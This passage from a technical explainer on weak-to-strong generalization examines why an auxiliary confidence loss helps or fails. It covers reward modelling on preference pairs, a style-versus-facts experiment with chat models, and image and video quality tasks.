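The confidence loss might have failed to solve reward modelling partly because of close pairs, where raters disagree about which reply is better. If 60% of raters would choose the second reply, 0.6 is the right prediction, but at α = 0.75 the confidence loss can raise the target to 0.9. To reach that target, the student may learn to rely on a difference that has little to do with quality, such as length, and then judge other pairs the same way.

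The exaggeration could also matter when developers use the reward model. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of 0.41 between the two scores, and 0.9 corresponds to 2.20. Reinforcement learning uses these scores, so it would reward an assistant about five times as strongly for a small improvement. OpenAI measured only the accuracy of the reward models and didn't train assistants with them.

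The noise explanation is untested on OpenAI's data, and results on public data don't clearly support it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the confidence loss helped on HH-RLHF, where accuracy was about 68%, but not on CAI-Harmless, where it was about 95%. If noise were the main problem, the loss should have helped more on CAI-Harmless. The comparison is weak, however, because a model at 95% has little room to improve.

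Low salience fits the reward-model results best. It explains why students gained so little even at their best training step, and why training without any ratings helped. It also partly explains why students overfit so little, since a student that never gets far ahead of its supervisor has little accuracy to lose by overfitting.

### A small weight on preference pairs

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* found a slight gain from the auxiliary confidence loss at α = 0.2 in a public test on preference pairs, using 4,000 weakly labelled pairs from CAI-Harmless. Replacing the loss's ordinary cross-entropy to the weak labels with reverse cross-entropy consistently improved the results further.

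The team gave a low weight (α) to the loss term that uses the student's own predictions, because that term can be unstable with small batches and theirs held only 16 pairs. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if the student could depart freely from its supervisor's labels.

The order of the replies could also cause trouble. In this study, the preferred reply always comes first in the formula, so the correct answer is always class 1. The median rule would harden half of the predictions to 0, so half would be wrong even for a perfect student. If a pair has a correct weak label of 0.9 and a wrong hardened prediction of 0, the target is 0.72 at α = 0.2, which is still on the correct side of 0.5, but 0.225 at α = 0.75. The paper describes a threshold without saying how to set it, so the team may have used a fixed one instead. A developer who uses the median rule on preferences should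 shuffle the order of the replies first.

### Trusting the student can lose the lesson

In some tasks, the supervisor has information that the student lacks. Somerstep and colleagues tested this by having small chat models teach larger ones to answer questions like a pirate. The supervisors had the right style but often got the facts wrong. The student, GPT-4o-mini, was more accurate but didn't talk like a pirate by default.

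They couldn't change the loss inside OpenAI's models, so they used a stand-in. Every training question appeared twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. This resembles the loss for whole chess moves above, with equal weight on the two answers. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the students' answers for content and style on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over four supervisors:

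| Method | Content, TruthfulQA | Style, TruthfulQA | Content, AlpacaEval | Style, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Bootstrapping through an intermediate model | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Rewritten labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

The stand-in kept the facts but lost most of the style. The chain of models taught the style well but let through many of the supervisors' factual errors, as one would expect from the reward-model results.

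The third method got closest to having both. Somerstep and colleagues showed the strong model several of the supervisor's answers as examples and asked it to answer the training questions again. The model picked up the style from the examples but used its own knowledge for the facts. They then fine-tuned it on these new answers.

Their theory explains the trade-off with a simple linear model. Training pulls the student towards the supervisor's labels, and a penalty pulls it back towards what it was before training. If α is the relative strength of the second pull, the student's expected squared error is at least

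(1 − α)² × supervisor's error + α² × original model's error

plus a term that is never negative. Here "error" means squared bias, and the original model's bias includes its lack of the new style. At α = 0.5, a quarter of each error remains. Raising α to 0.75 leaves only a sixteenth of the supervisor's error but nine-sixteenths of the original model's. As long as both are wrong in some way, no choice of α removes all the error.

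The experiment probably exaggerates how much this problem affects the confidence loss. The strong model's answers had to be generated before training began, so they stayed in its ordinary style throughout. With the real loss, the student learns mostly from the supervisor during the warm-up, and its own predictions change as it learns. By the time α is large, its most likely answer might already be in the pirate style.

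Reward modelling may contain some of the same conflict. Pretraining can teach a model to recognise accurate replies, but it may not teach the model how long or how cautious a company wants its assistant's replies to be. Only the labels contain that information, and a student could fail to learn it if training reinforces the student's own predictions too early. Nobody has tested how much of the ChatGPT preference data depends on such information. The results of Goel and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, though, since their students agreed with the supervisor less than half the time on questions that the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling got wrong.

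### Images and videos

Having many classes needn't rule out the confidence loss, because hard bootstrapping began with image classification, where there are often many classes. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise much stronger vision models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained only a new output layer and used no confidence term. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images and the better student on 64.2%, while the same student model reached 74.9% when trained on true labels. The PGR was therefore about 0.42, so a better loss could still have improved the student's accuracy a lot.

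*Vision Superalignment* (2024) proposes *adaptive confidence distillation* for this kind of model, reasoning that imperfect labels can still guide a stronger model if training handles them properly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses this method as a baseline, alongside the original confidence loss, for image and text classification, again with AlexNet as the supervisor for images.

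Judging video quality is the task most like reward modelling, as the right answer is also a matter of human opinion. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to compare pairs of videos. Five existing quality models supplied some of the labels. Others came from videos the team had damaged on purpose, for example by blurring them, so they knew which one was better.

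Cao and colleagues added a confidence loss whose weight adapts to how reliable the labels seem. On videos like those the supervisors had trained on, the rank correlation between the student's scores and human ratings barely changed, going from 0.858 to 0.857. On less familiar kinds of video, such as gaming footage, they report clear gains.

So the loss can help on a subjective task with paired examples, but the number of possible answers may matter. The video student had five, from "superior" to "inferior" with "similar" in the middle, so it could be confident that two videos were about equally good. A reward model trained on ChatGPT's preference data has only two, so greater confidence always means a stronger preference for one of the replies. Adding a third answer for near-ties would be a simple way to test whether having only two is part of the problem.

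The split between familiar and unfamiliar videos may also matter for other tests of the loss. On familiar videos, the supervisors were already about as good as a student trained on human ratings, so the loss had little to correct in their labels. They were weak mainly on unfamiliar videos, so a test on familiar videos alone would not have shown the benefit.
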